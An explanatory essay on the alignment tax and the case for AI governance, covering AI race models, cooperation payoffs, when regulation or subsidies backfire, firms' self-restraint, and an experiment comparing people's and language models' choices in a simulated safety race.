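# The case for AI governance from the alignment tax, and public support for cautious AI development

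## What the alignment tax is and why it is said to call for rules

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers, its users and society intend. AI governance means the laws, standards, agreements and oversight bodies that shape how people build and use AI. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is a metaphor for the extra burden of building an aligned AI system compared with an equally capable unaligned one. This burden consists of researchers' time, computing power, delay and lost performance. Many advocates of AI governance argue that competing companies will take on too little of it unless a rule binds them all.

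The maker of a self-driving car can make it safer by capping its speed, but every passenger then arrives a little later. This example of the alignment tax comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an early and unusually full statement of the argument for rules by three researchers then at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The paper also counts the costs of testing and of research into a system's social effects, and the revenue a company forgoes when it declines to build something lucrative but harmful.

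The size of the alignment tax depends partly on whose intentions the system has to serve. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for institutions that fund or support alignment work, defines alignment more narrowly, as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Developers get much of the benefit from this kind of alignment, since a chatbot that ignores its developer's instructions is a poor product. They have less commercial reason to make a system serve society's intentions. For example, a model that helps a customer break into someone else's network does what that customer wants, and the developer earns nothing from the customer by preventing it.

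### Paying the tax or shrinking it

If aligning an AI system did not reduce its performance, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned one. If alignment removed all of its performance, the only choice would be between an unaligned system and none. markovial and Dakara, who wrote an Alignment Forum entry on the term, expect the actual loss to fall between these extremes.

In a 2020 talk that the online entry *alignment tax* cites as the source of the idea, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to a tax of this middling kind. One is to persuade individual developers to bear the tax, or to coordinate groups of them to bear it together. The other is to reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding more efficient ways to align existing kinds.

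Of the responses to the alignment tax, getting companies to pay it is the one that needs governance. Reducing the tax takes research, which a government can fund, but no rule is needed to make companies adopt a technique that costs nothing. A conscientious company also doesn't need a law to pay its own share. Rules are needed when paying would be ruinous or pointless unless rivals paid too. Research still matters to the case for rules, because a lower tax leaves less for them to enforce.

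### What the tax consists of

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he worked on safety at OpenAI, Jan Leike divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' hours, computing for training and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a trained but unaligned model into one aligned enough to release.

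His rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment work took about nine months the first time. Once the team could reuse its data and code, it could make a pretty good model in three months. He did not expect to keep saving time that way, because models will at some point do work that people struggle to evaluate, and the existing methods rely on human evaluation.

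Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took on both of these burdens in late 2026. It moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, partly to improve the model's alignment, and planned to assign more than 100 additional employees to alignment and safety work, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Lost performance is harder to price, because a few points on a benchmark do not translate into money. Leike instead measures how much more computing the aligned model needs, when it is used, to match the unaligned model's score. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. This measure fits the definition of the tax well because it compares the systems at equal capability.

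Suppose the aligned model catches up only if it generates two answers to every question and keeps the better one. It does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. Now suppose it falls short on just one task in ten, and on those tasks it has to generate four answers. Nine tenths of the work costs what it did before and one tenth costs four times as much:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

The tax is 30%. Leike wrote 40% in his post because he multiplied four answers by 10%, which counts the one answer the unaligned model would have generated anyway. A reader pointed out the error. In general, generating n answers on a fraction f of tasks increases computing by a fraction f × (n − 1), not counting the computing needed to pick the best one.

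Whether 30% is a lot depends on the market. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because customers can easily switch suppliers. Yet he could imagine tolerating ten or even a hundred times the cost for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers. If such research would otherwise take 1% of a new model's development cost, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%.

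Which disadvantage matters most also depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier drawn a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. He imagined a race in which the first AI project to reach some level of ability pulls decisively ahead of everyone. A rival system that was twice as capable at half the price would still lose that race if it took 100 days longer to build. In an economic contest spread over decades, price and performance decide the outcome, and the date hardly matters. A subsidy for computing would therefore do little for a developer who mainly fears coming second.

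### The argument for a common rule

The case for rules runs as follows:

1. Aligning an AI system costs performance, money or time.
2. The developer bears that cost, while other people share the harm if the system is misaligned.
3. A developer that skips the cost gains ground on rivals that pay it.
4. Therefore, without a common rule (a limit or duty that binds every competing developer at once), developers pay too little.

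"Too little" means less than would be best for society. Askell and colleagues add that it may also be less than the companies themselves would prefer, which would explain why some of them ask for limits on their own freedom.

Alignment takes staff and computing, but its effect on performance is less certain. Alignment training sometimes raises a model's benchmark scores, which Leike calls a negative tax. Researchers measure the effect by comparing a model before and after alignment training. If they found that the whole tax was close to zero, the argument for rules would have very little basis, at least for the models they had measured.

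The claim about who bears the harm rests on the economic concept of an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose choice causes it. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver, who might have paid more for a safer car, but also pedestrians, who bought nothing from Volkswagen and so cannot reward it for being careful.

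Car makers fit decent brakes because buyers, courts and regulators make them bear much of the harm that bad brakes cause. Askell and colleagues think these pressures act on AI companies too, but more weakly. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, and even the companies have trouble predicting how it will fail. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay, so the company may give too little weight to a catastrophe. To test whether the pressures are weaker, one would look at who suffered in actual incidents, what courts and insurers made developers pay, and how much customers knew.

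An externality alone can lead companies to underspend on alignment to some degree. A monopolist would also neglect harm to bystanders, and Leike notes that expense and delay discourage alignment even without competition. Competition gives each company a reason to cut further. In the mechanism that Askell and colleagues describe, one company spends less on safety to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have reason to cut too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as if they had kept spending, but with riskier systems.

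Leike offers a possible example. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and those competitors were more widely adopted. The products also differed in other ways, so he claims only a correlation.

The mechanism works only if companies benefit from moving faster, and they may not. Askell and colleagues concede that companies which enter a market late often do better, since they can borrow from the leader's research and learn from its customers. They describe their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. A company that skips safety work can also lose staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's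 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this with approval but worries that some recruits name the practice only to look like a good fit.

Amodei does not think this pull is strong enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Many people in the industry agree. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) signed a letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked for the tools to slow AI development in future, not for an immediate slowdown. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the labs'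 position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant gains by defecting although all would do better by cooperating.

The signatories have experienced the competitive pressure themselves, so their statement is some evidence of it. It does not show how much safety work the pressure has displaced. Formal models of races can show when a developer would gain by skipping the alignment tax, but the record of what developers did under competition is better evidence of whether they gain in practice.

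Even if all of this holds, the common rule need not be a statute. Drug companies also profit from speed but do not race to the bottom on safety, and Askell and colleagues think the best explanation is a mixture of regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure. Amodei argues against relying on a voluntary pact among AI companies because, as InfoCom reports his view, one company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

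Competition law makes a private agreement between companies even harder. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this guidance may not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development. Several current and former officials doubt that safety work needs an antitrust exemption.

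Amodei's company has a stake in the answer. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb its fixed costs and small ones cannot. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe said that many of the safety concerns are sincere, but that cheaper rivals also threaten the companies voicing them. Neither objection refutes the premises, since a rule can correct a real failure and also enrich its sponsors. The objections do matter for choosing a rule, and the useful evidence for that choice is how particular rules change companies' behaviour and whom they shut out.

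### The separate claim about public support

Advocates of governance often add that the public wants caution. This is a separate, democratic argument, and its premises are that most people want companies to develop AI more carefully and that governments should act on what most people want. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, argued in a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz that democratic processes, not individual companies, should decide the pace of AI.

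Dave Karpf's response to Amodei, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), shows how different the two arguments are. Karpf fully accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to leaving the remedy to Amodei and his industry. His objection is about who decides, so it would stand even if the companies chose the right pace.

Neither the argument from the alignment tax nor public support for caution can prove the other. People may favour caution because they distrust the companies or fear for their jobs, without any view on whether competition reduces spending on safety, and a majority can be wrong about how a market works. Even if competition does reduce that spending, the public may not support caution. People may be unaware of the harm, like river users who have never heard of the factory poisoning the water, and voters who understand the externality may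 still prefer the cheaper product.

Evidence for the democratic claim has to come from the public. Polls show what people say they want, and they are more informative when the question states the downsides of caution. Survey experiments that vary a proposal's features can show which ones affect support. Elections are a stricter test because voters have to weigh AI against everything else they care about. None of this evidence can establish that a government ought to follow majority opinion on a technical matter, because that is a question of political principle.

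## Theory: why competing developers may spend too little on safety

In theory, competition can lead AI developers to take risks that none of them would take without rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how with a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
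2. Each team chooses its safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins.
4. With probability s, the winner's AI works. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

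The alignment tax applies in the third step, where each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. The number µ sets how much capability matters relative to that tax. If µ is large, the most capable team usually wins anyway, so a team gains little by cutting safety, but if µ is small, a modest cut can put a less capable team ahead.

### How far the teams cut safety

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Without this knowledge, all the teams are in the same position, so we can look for one safety level that they would all choose. Their choices must form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team would gain by changing only its own safety level.

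Take a team that lowers its safety from s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), which equals se. The cut therefore gains the team

ε × se/µ

But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. That costs it

ε × 1/n

The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the cost. It stops where the two are equal:

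s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise they cut safety, but not to zero, because winning is worth less as the winning AI becomes more likely to fail.

Now let µ be 1. Two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety of 1/(1 × 2), or 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is 0% for two teams and 60% for five.

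The two hostile teams are worse off than they need to be. Each wins half the time, and the winning AI works half the time, so each expects a payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time but would expect 0.5. However, one team could then cut its safety to 0.75, win 72% of the races and raise its own expected payoff to 0.54, while the careful team's fell to 0.28. Both teams would therefore gain from a common rule requiring complete safety, even though neither would follow it alone.

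Lowering the alignment tax also reduces the risk. If safety measures slowed teams down half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. The risk would fall from 50% to zero for two hostile teams, but only from 80% to 60% for five.

The model is useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real companies.

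### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Suppose instead that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to fight for first place as long as

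s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or complete safety if its lead is big enough. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and one that leads by 0.05 chooses 0.05. If there are also two teams and µ is 1, the average lead is one third, so the average risk is 67%, up from 50% when the teams have no information.

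Information raises the risk here because a team that knows the race is close knows that a small cut in safety can decide it. For a team that doesn't know where it stands, the same cut only slightly improves the odds of winning. Information does make some races safer, since a leader who is far ahead can be careful and still win. But with two teams and µ at 1, the lead is below 0.5 in three quarters of races, so most leaders take more risk with the information than they would without it.

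Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When enmity is lower, full openness about capability can be safer than secrecy, where each team knows only its own. Secrecy becomes safer again if capability matters more. When µ, the importance of capability, is 2, two hostile teams face a 33% risk under secrecy and 42% under openness. This is because under secrecy only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too.

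All of this assumes that the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption in a model of two states racing to build a dangerous technology. A lead only improves a state's odds of winning, and the race's decisiveness, m, determines by how much. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20.

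In their model, ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. In the example they plot, this happens once m, which measures decisiveness, passes 6. Below that, closely matched states gain too little from a small cut in safety to make one, and states that learn they are far apart still compete less.

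Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their arsenal, American planners privately believed that they were far behind, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers picked this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model. Their result still implies that the danger of publishing what AI systems can do depends on how close the developers are and how much a small lead is worth.

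### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

In these models, nobody outside the race can reward safety or punish carelessness. Customers, courts and regulators do both in ordinary markets, though Askell and colleagues think they put less pressure on AI companies. Their argument starts from a standard result in economics that companies would invest the right amount in safety if markets worked well and everyone knew exactly how much harm a product would do. Real customers know less than this, so courts and regulators have to provide the rest of the incentive.

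Each of these pressures has a weakness when the product is an advanced AI system:

- **Customers** can wait to see which products fail. That works for toasters but not for a system whose first serious failure might be catastrophic or irreversible.
- **Courts** have trouble with harm that is spread thinly across society. If AI makes people stop trusting what they read online, it is hard to hold any one company liable, and future generations cannot sue at all.
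- **Regulators** may be too strict or too lax if they can't measure how risky a system is. They may also act too slowly, and companies can move to another country.

Externalities add to the problem. When a court buys biased software to assess defendants before trial, the defendants suffer from the bias. Sudden progress would make the problem worse, because a company that leapt years ahead of its rivals could use its advantage before customers or courts had time to react. Askell and colleagues think checks before release might work better in that case. They treat such a leap as hypothetical, and the case for rules doesn't depend on it.

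Their account dates from 2019, when little regulation targeted AI specifically, so the point about regulators is the most likely to be outdated. Measuring risk would still be a problem even under a well-drafted law.

### When companies would cooperate

Askell and colleagues call a race in which developers underinvest in safety a collective action problem, a class that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The public can benefit when companies fail to solve such problems. In a price war, for example, the companies would all prefer higher prices, but customers gain from the lower ones. When companies fail to cooperate on safety, the public is harmed along with them.

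Whether a company should cooperate depends on four payoffs. Call them A if both companies develop responsibly, B if it alone does, C if only its rival does, and D if neither does. If the company thinks its rival will be responsible with probability p, being responsible pays when

pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other will probably cooperate (p is high).
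- **Shared upside:** mutual cooperation is valuable (A is high).
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone loses little (B is not too low).
- **Low advantage:** exploiting a cooperative rival gains little (C is low).
- **Shared downside:** mutual carelessness is bad for both (D is low).

Suppose A is 3, B is 0, C is 4 and D is 1. Responsibility is then worth 3p and carelessness is worth 3p + 1, so carelessness is the better choice no matter how much the companies trust each other. Trust can solve the problem only if something first lowers C, the payoff for being careless while the other company is responsible. If C falls to 2.5, for example, responsibility becomes the better choice once p is above two thirds.

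This also limits what we can conclude from the result about information. Knowing a rival's capabilities can intensify a close race, but knowing that the rival has kept up its safety work raises p and makes cooperation easier. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because they can build trust and retaliate when a rival doesn't cooperate. Askell and colleagues therefore expect a one-off game like this to be too pessimistic about cooperation. But they note that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival has broken an agreement.

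### How people and language models play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race for money. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies; 340 people finished. Each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

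The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

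The best strategy depends heavily on the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. At 10%, the players lose nothing by racing. At 60%, both would do better by staying Safe, but a player who stays Safe against an Unsafe rival gets only about 5 units. At 90%, winning is so dangerous that a player does better by losing. A player who starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 units.

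Fernández Domingos and Han modelled this with a population of players who tend to copy successful strategies. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the model and reported how often its players choose Unsafe at the main setting. People behaved very differently from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by people |
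|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The experimenters had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People were not safer at 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The model came closer to the data once the experimenters gave payoffs little influence and let players change strategy at random more often. With that much randomness, though, almost any model would predict a nearly even split.

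People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, but this is weak evidence that they responded to risk. The experimenters added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the experimenters adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. In one, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates associated being behind with choosing Unsafe less often. Fernández Domingos and Han warn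 that none of these associations shows cause and effect.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot measure how much competition adds to risk-taking. It also does not cover harm to bystanders, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

Pham and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost always when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall rate of 33% suggests that it also avoided Unsafe at 60% risk, where the theory predicts that players will choose it. This was a good outcome for the two copies, because at that risk they earn more when both choose Safe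 than when both choose Unsafe.

It is unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In the models they tested for sensitivity to wording, describing a company's executive as very risk-seeking rather than very cautious raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. They also ran races with three to five players for two models, and Unsafe choices did not rise steadily as players were added. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests they would, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this was not a clean test.

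Laboratory evidence supports only part of the theory. Many people take the faster, riskier option when both players would earn more by holding back. But they don't adjust to the size of the risk as the equilibrium requires, which is a reason to distrust precise predictions from race models.

### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner. If several companies can profit from advanced AI, a company loses less by coming second, which has the same effect as lower enmity and makes the teams more careful. The race may also have no definite end. Askell and colleagues point out that companies would still hurry to stay ahead, particularly if the gap between them was small, but a company with a large lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

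If more than one developer succeeds, more than one could also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues analysed a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk as well. In the earlier example with µ at 1, if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, the risk for two fully hostile teams that know neither team's capabilities rises from 50% to 75%. Part of each team's safety effort now protects a world in which its rival has won, and a hostile team places no value on that outcome.

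The model also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that more safety always slows the team down. Real developers can change their level of safety during the race, which affects their incentives because they can match a rival's increases as well as its cuts. Models that add a regulator, subsidies or mutual restraint change the incentives further. Competition would not drive down spending on safety work that also improves the product.

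Finally, the model assumes that the teams know exactly how likely their AI is to cause a disaster and how bad that would be for them. It leaves out everyone else's losses, so it understates the shortfall in safety if the public has more to lose than the companies do. Real companies may also misjudge the risk. Askell and colleagues note that a company could underinvest in safety unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences. An overconfident company would do this even without a rival, so easing competitive pressure would not correct the mistake.

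## Theory: when rules help, when they backfire and when firms restrain themselves

Even if competition makes AI developers careless, not every rule will make them safer. A rule's effect depends on how dangerous the technology is, which companies the rule binds, and whether it limits their speed or only makes them spend more on safety.

### When careful companies lose out

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out when a race needs a rule. In their model, companies race in pairs and copy whatever strategy earns more. Careless companies work v times as fast as careful ones, but each runs a risk q of a setback that wipes out its winnings. The first to finish wins a prize, and companies that tie split it.

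Suppose the prize is large and near, so that income earned along the way hardly matters. If two careful companies race, call what each earns per unit of time 1. Then:

- If both are careless, each earns v(1 − q). They finish sooner but may lose everything.
- If only one is careless, it wins the whole prize and earns 2v(1 − q), while its careful rival earns almost nothing.

Two careful companies do better than two careless ones when v(1 − q) is below 1, which means

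q > 1 − 1/v

But care can still die out, because companies copy whoever earns most. If half the companies are careful, a careful one earns 1/2 on average and a careless one earns 3v(1 − q)/2. Care therefore spreads only if

q > 1 − 1/(3v)

If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, companies are careful without any rule. Below 33%, companies earn more by being careless, even when both are. Between the two, companies face a dilemma. At a risk of 60%, for example, two careful companies earn 1 each and two careless ones earn 0.6 each, but a company that is careless alone earns 1.2. A rule that kept both careful would therefore benefit both.

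The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han used the same speeds and one risk level from each of these three ranges. People were no more careful at the highest risk than at the middle one, so real companies' behavior may not match the three ranges this closely.

Sanctions can do damage when the risk is low. At a risk of 10%, two careless companies earn 1.35 each, and making both careful would cut each one's earnings by about a quarter. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful companies that can slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge, but lose some speed themselves. In the model, such punishment can curb carelessness but can also hold back useful innovation. Rewarding careful companies with extra speed avoided this drawback in several scenarios.

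Narrower sanctions may avoid it too. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that punishing companies for carelessness only when they had voluntarily committed to safety greatly reduced carelessness in the dilemma range without suppressing harmless speed.

This analysis counts only the companies' own gains and losses. If each setback also harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the company, carelessness would stop being worthwhile overall at a risk of 17% instead of 33%. The thresholds also assume a short race. Han and colleagues found that when the prize is far off and income along the way matters more, careful companies can prevail at a risk of 60%, and in some conditions the companies would gain from taking more risk than they do.

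### Making computing dearer or cheaper

A government can also influence AI developers through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied companies that divide their computing between performance and safety. Better performance raises a company's chance of winning a prize, and a disaster destroys the prize and harms everyone in the race. Two formulas describe what the computing buys:

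performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing, and A and B are constants. The size of the alignment tax is θ. If performance rises by 1% while spending on safety stays the same, safety falls by about θ%. A negative θ means better performance makes safety cheaper.

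"Safety" in these formulas means the odds against a company causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 is a 4-to-1 chance of avoiding one, or 80%. Suppose computing gets cheaper and a company doubles what it uses for both purposes. Its safety changes by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the factor is 0.71, and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 80% to 74%. If θ is instead 0.5, the factor is 1.19 and the chance rises to 83%. The threshold is θ = α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies when identical companies choose freely how to divide their computing. More expensive computing makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If the alignment tax is smaller than that, a levy on computing makes AI more dangerous.

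Subsidies for a single company are harder to get right. Unless θ is low, a modest subsidy reduces safety, because extra computing goes into performance faster than safety can keep up. A very large subsidy increases safety, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can stop worrying about performance and spend its subsidised computing on safety.

In this model, a government subsidy for the most cautious company reliably improves safety only if that company thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and no company but the winner can cause a disaster. If the company is only somewhat more cautious, the subsidy often reduces overall safety. If caution instead means expecting a disaster to do more harm, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious company, because the cautious one will sacrifice less safety to keep up.

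Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in all of them, but they did not prove these results. They assume that the prize is the same however capable the winning AI is. If companies value capability for its own sake, even a very large subsidy may not make the favoured company safe.

### Rules on only part of the supply chain

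Many AI products are made by two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak rule on the second company alone can make the product less safe, even though that company seems the natural one to regulate because it knows how customers will use the product.

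In a simple version of their model, the product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Say they split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose the law requires the adapting company to deliver at least 0.49. The builder can add nothing, because it knows that its partner must make up the difference. Their formulas give these outcomes:

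| Minimum safety required by law | Final safety | Builder's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 from the adapter | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 from the adapter | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the builder and 1.00 from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the builder would lose too much revenue by leaving all the work to its partner. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever each company gets part of the revenue.

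They also proved that requiring both companies to meet minimums slightly above the unregulated levels leaves both better off. The companies could not achieve this just by promising each other to do more. The adapter moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised, so its promise isn't believable without a law.

This model has no rival, so the shortfall comes from sharing revenue, not from racing. Customers in the model also pay more for any added safety. If they couldn't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, neither company would have this reason to invest in safety, and stricter rules would be less likely to pay for themselves.

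### When companies restrain themselves

Companies that share the risk of a disaster may slow down without government intervention. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a standstill (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither company's AI is ahead of safety research. Once either is ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. The alignment tax in this model is only delay, since the only way to be safe is to wait.

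A company's profit grows at rate a as its own AI improves and shrinks at a lower rate b as its rival's improves. Suppose both start level with safety research. What they do depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters strike. (When this rate rises as the companies get further ahead, Fudenberg and Koh use a kind of average.) There are three possibilities:

- **Low hazard**, below (1 − g)(a − b). Both companies profit more from racing than from pacing, meaning that they advance no faster than safety research. They race.
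- **Middling hazard**, up to (1 − g)a. Pacing is at least as profitable for both, but each will pace only if it expects the other to do so. Racing and pacing are both Nash equilibria.
- **High hazard**, above (1 − g)a. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing isn't, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

If a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3, which previously led only to racing, would then support pacing and rule out permanent racing. Funding safety research can therefore slow a race without any limit on speed.

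In the middle range, the companies' expectations of each other decide the outcome. In one example, a company that is slightly ahead can wait for its rival to catch up. If the rival will never stop racing, waiting earns the leader about 1.5% less than racing, so it races. If the rival will start pacing once it has caught up, waiting earns the leader more than racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If each company can see only the models its rival has released, which lag behind the ones the rival uses internally, a company can race in secret for the length of that lag and have a lasting lead by the time its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With a at 2, b at 1, g at 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest workable lag of about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.7, it is only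 0.20. The unit is arbitrary, but the comparison shows that the lag must be shorter when companies have less to fear. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal progress sooner.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a close race more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. Here, a company that starts to race can expect its rival to race too, so being watched deters it.

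Self-restraint has limits even with full transparency. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The companies also weigh only their own lost profits, so they may race when the hazard is still far too high for everyone else.

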